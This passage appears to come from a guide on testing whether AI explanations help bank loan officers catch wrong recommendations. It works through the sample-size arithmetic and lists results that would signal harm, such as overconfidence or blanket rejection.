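Here n is the number of wrong recommendations that each group must judge, p is the average rate of recovery, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. With n wrong recommendations per group, an experiment has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size. To detect a rise in error recovery from 40 to 50 per cent, the bank needs 16 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 0.01, or about 400 wrong recommendations per group. If each officer judged eight, that would take 50 officers per group, and somewhat more in practice because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. Each group in Palod and colleagues' experiment judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the experiment could easily miss a difference of this size. A bank with fewer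 officers could have each of them judge some files with an explanation and others without one, in random order.

Some results should worry the bank even if officers like the explanation:

- Officers become more confident, but their decisions don't improve.
- They accept more wrong recommendations as well as more right ones.
- They correct more errors only because they have started rejecting recommendations in general.
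- They score lower than they would have by accepting everything.
- Trainees benefit, but experienced officers do worse than they did without the explanation.
- Most of the improvement comes from one or two files whose explanations happened to contain an obvious slip.

If any of these appears, the bank can change what officers see without changing what it tells applicants. It could replace a one-sided justification with the figures and page numbers behind it, or have officers record their own decision before they see the recommendation.
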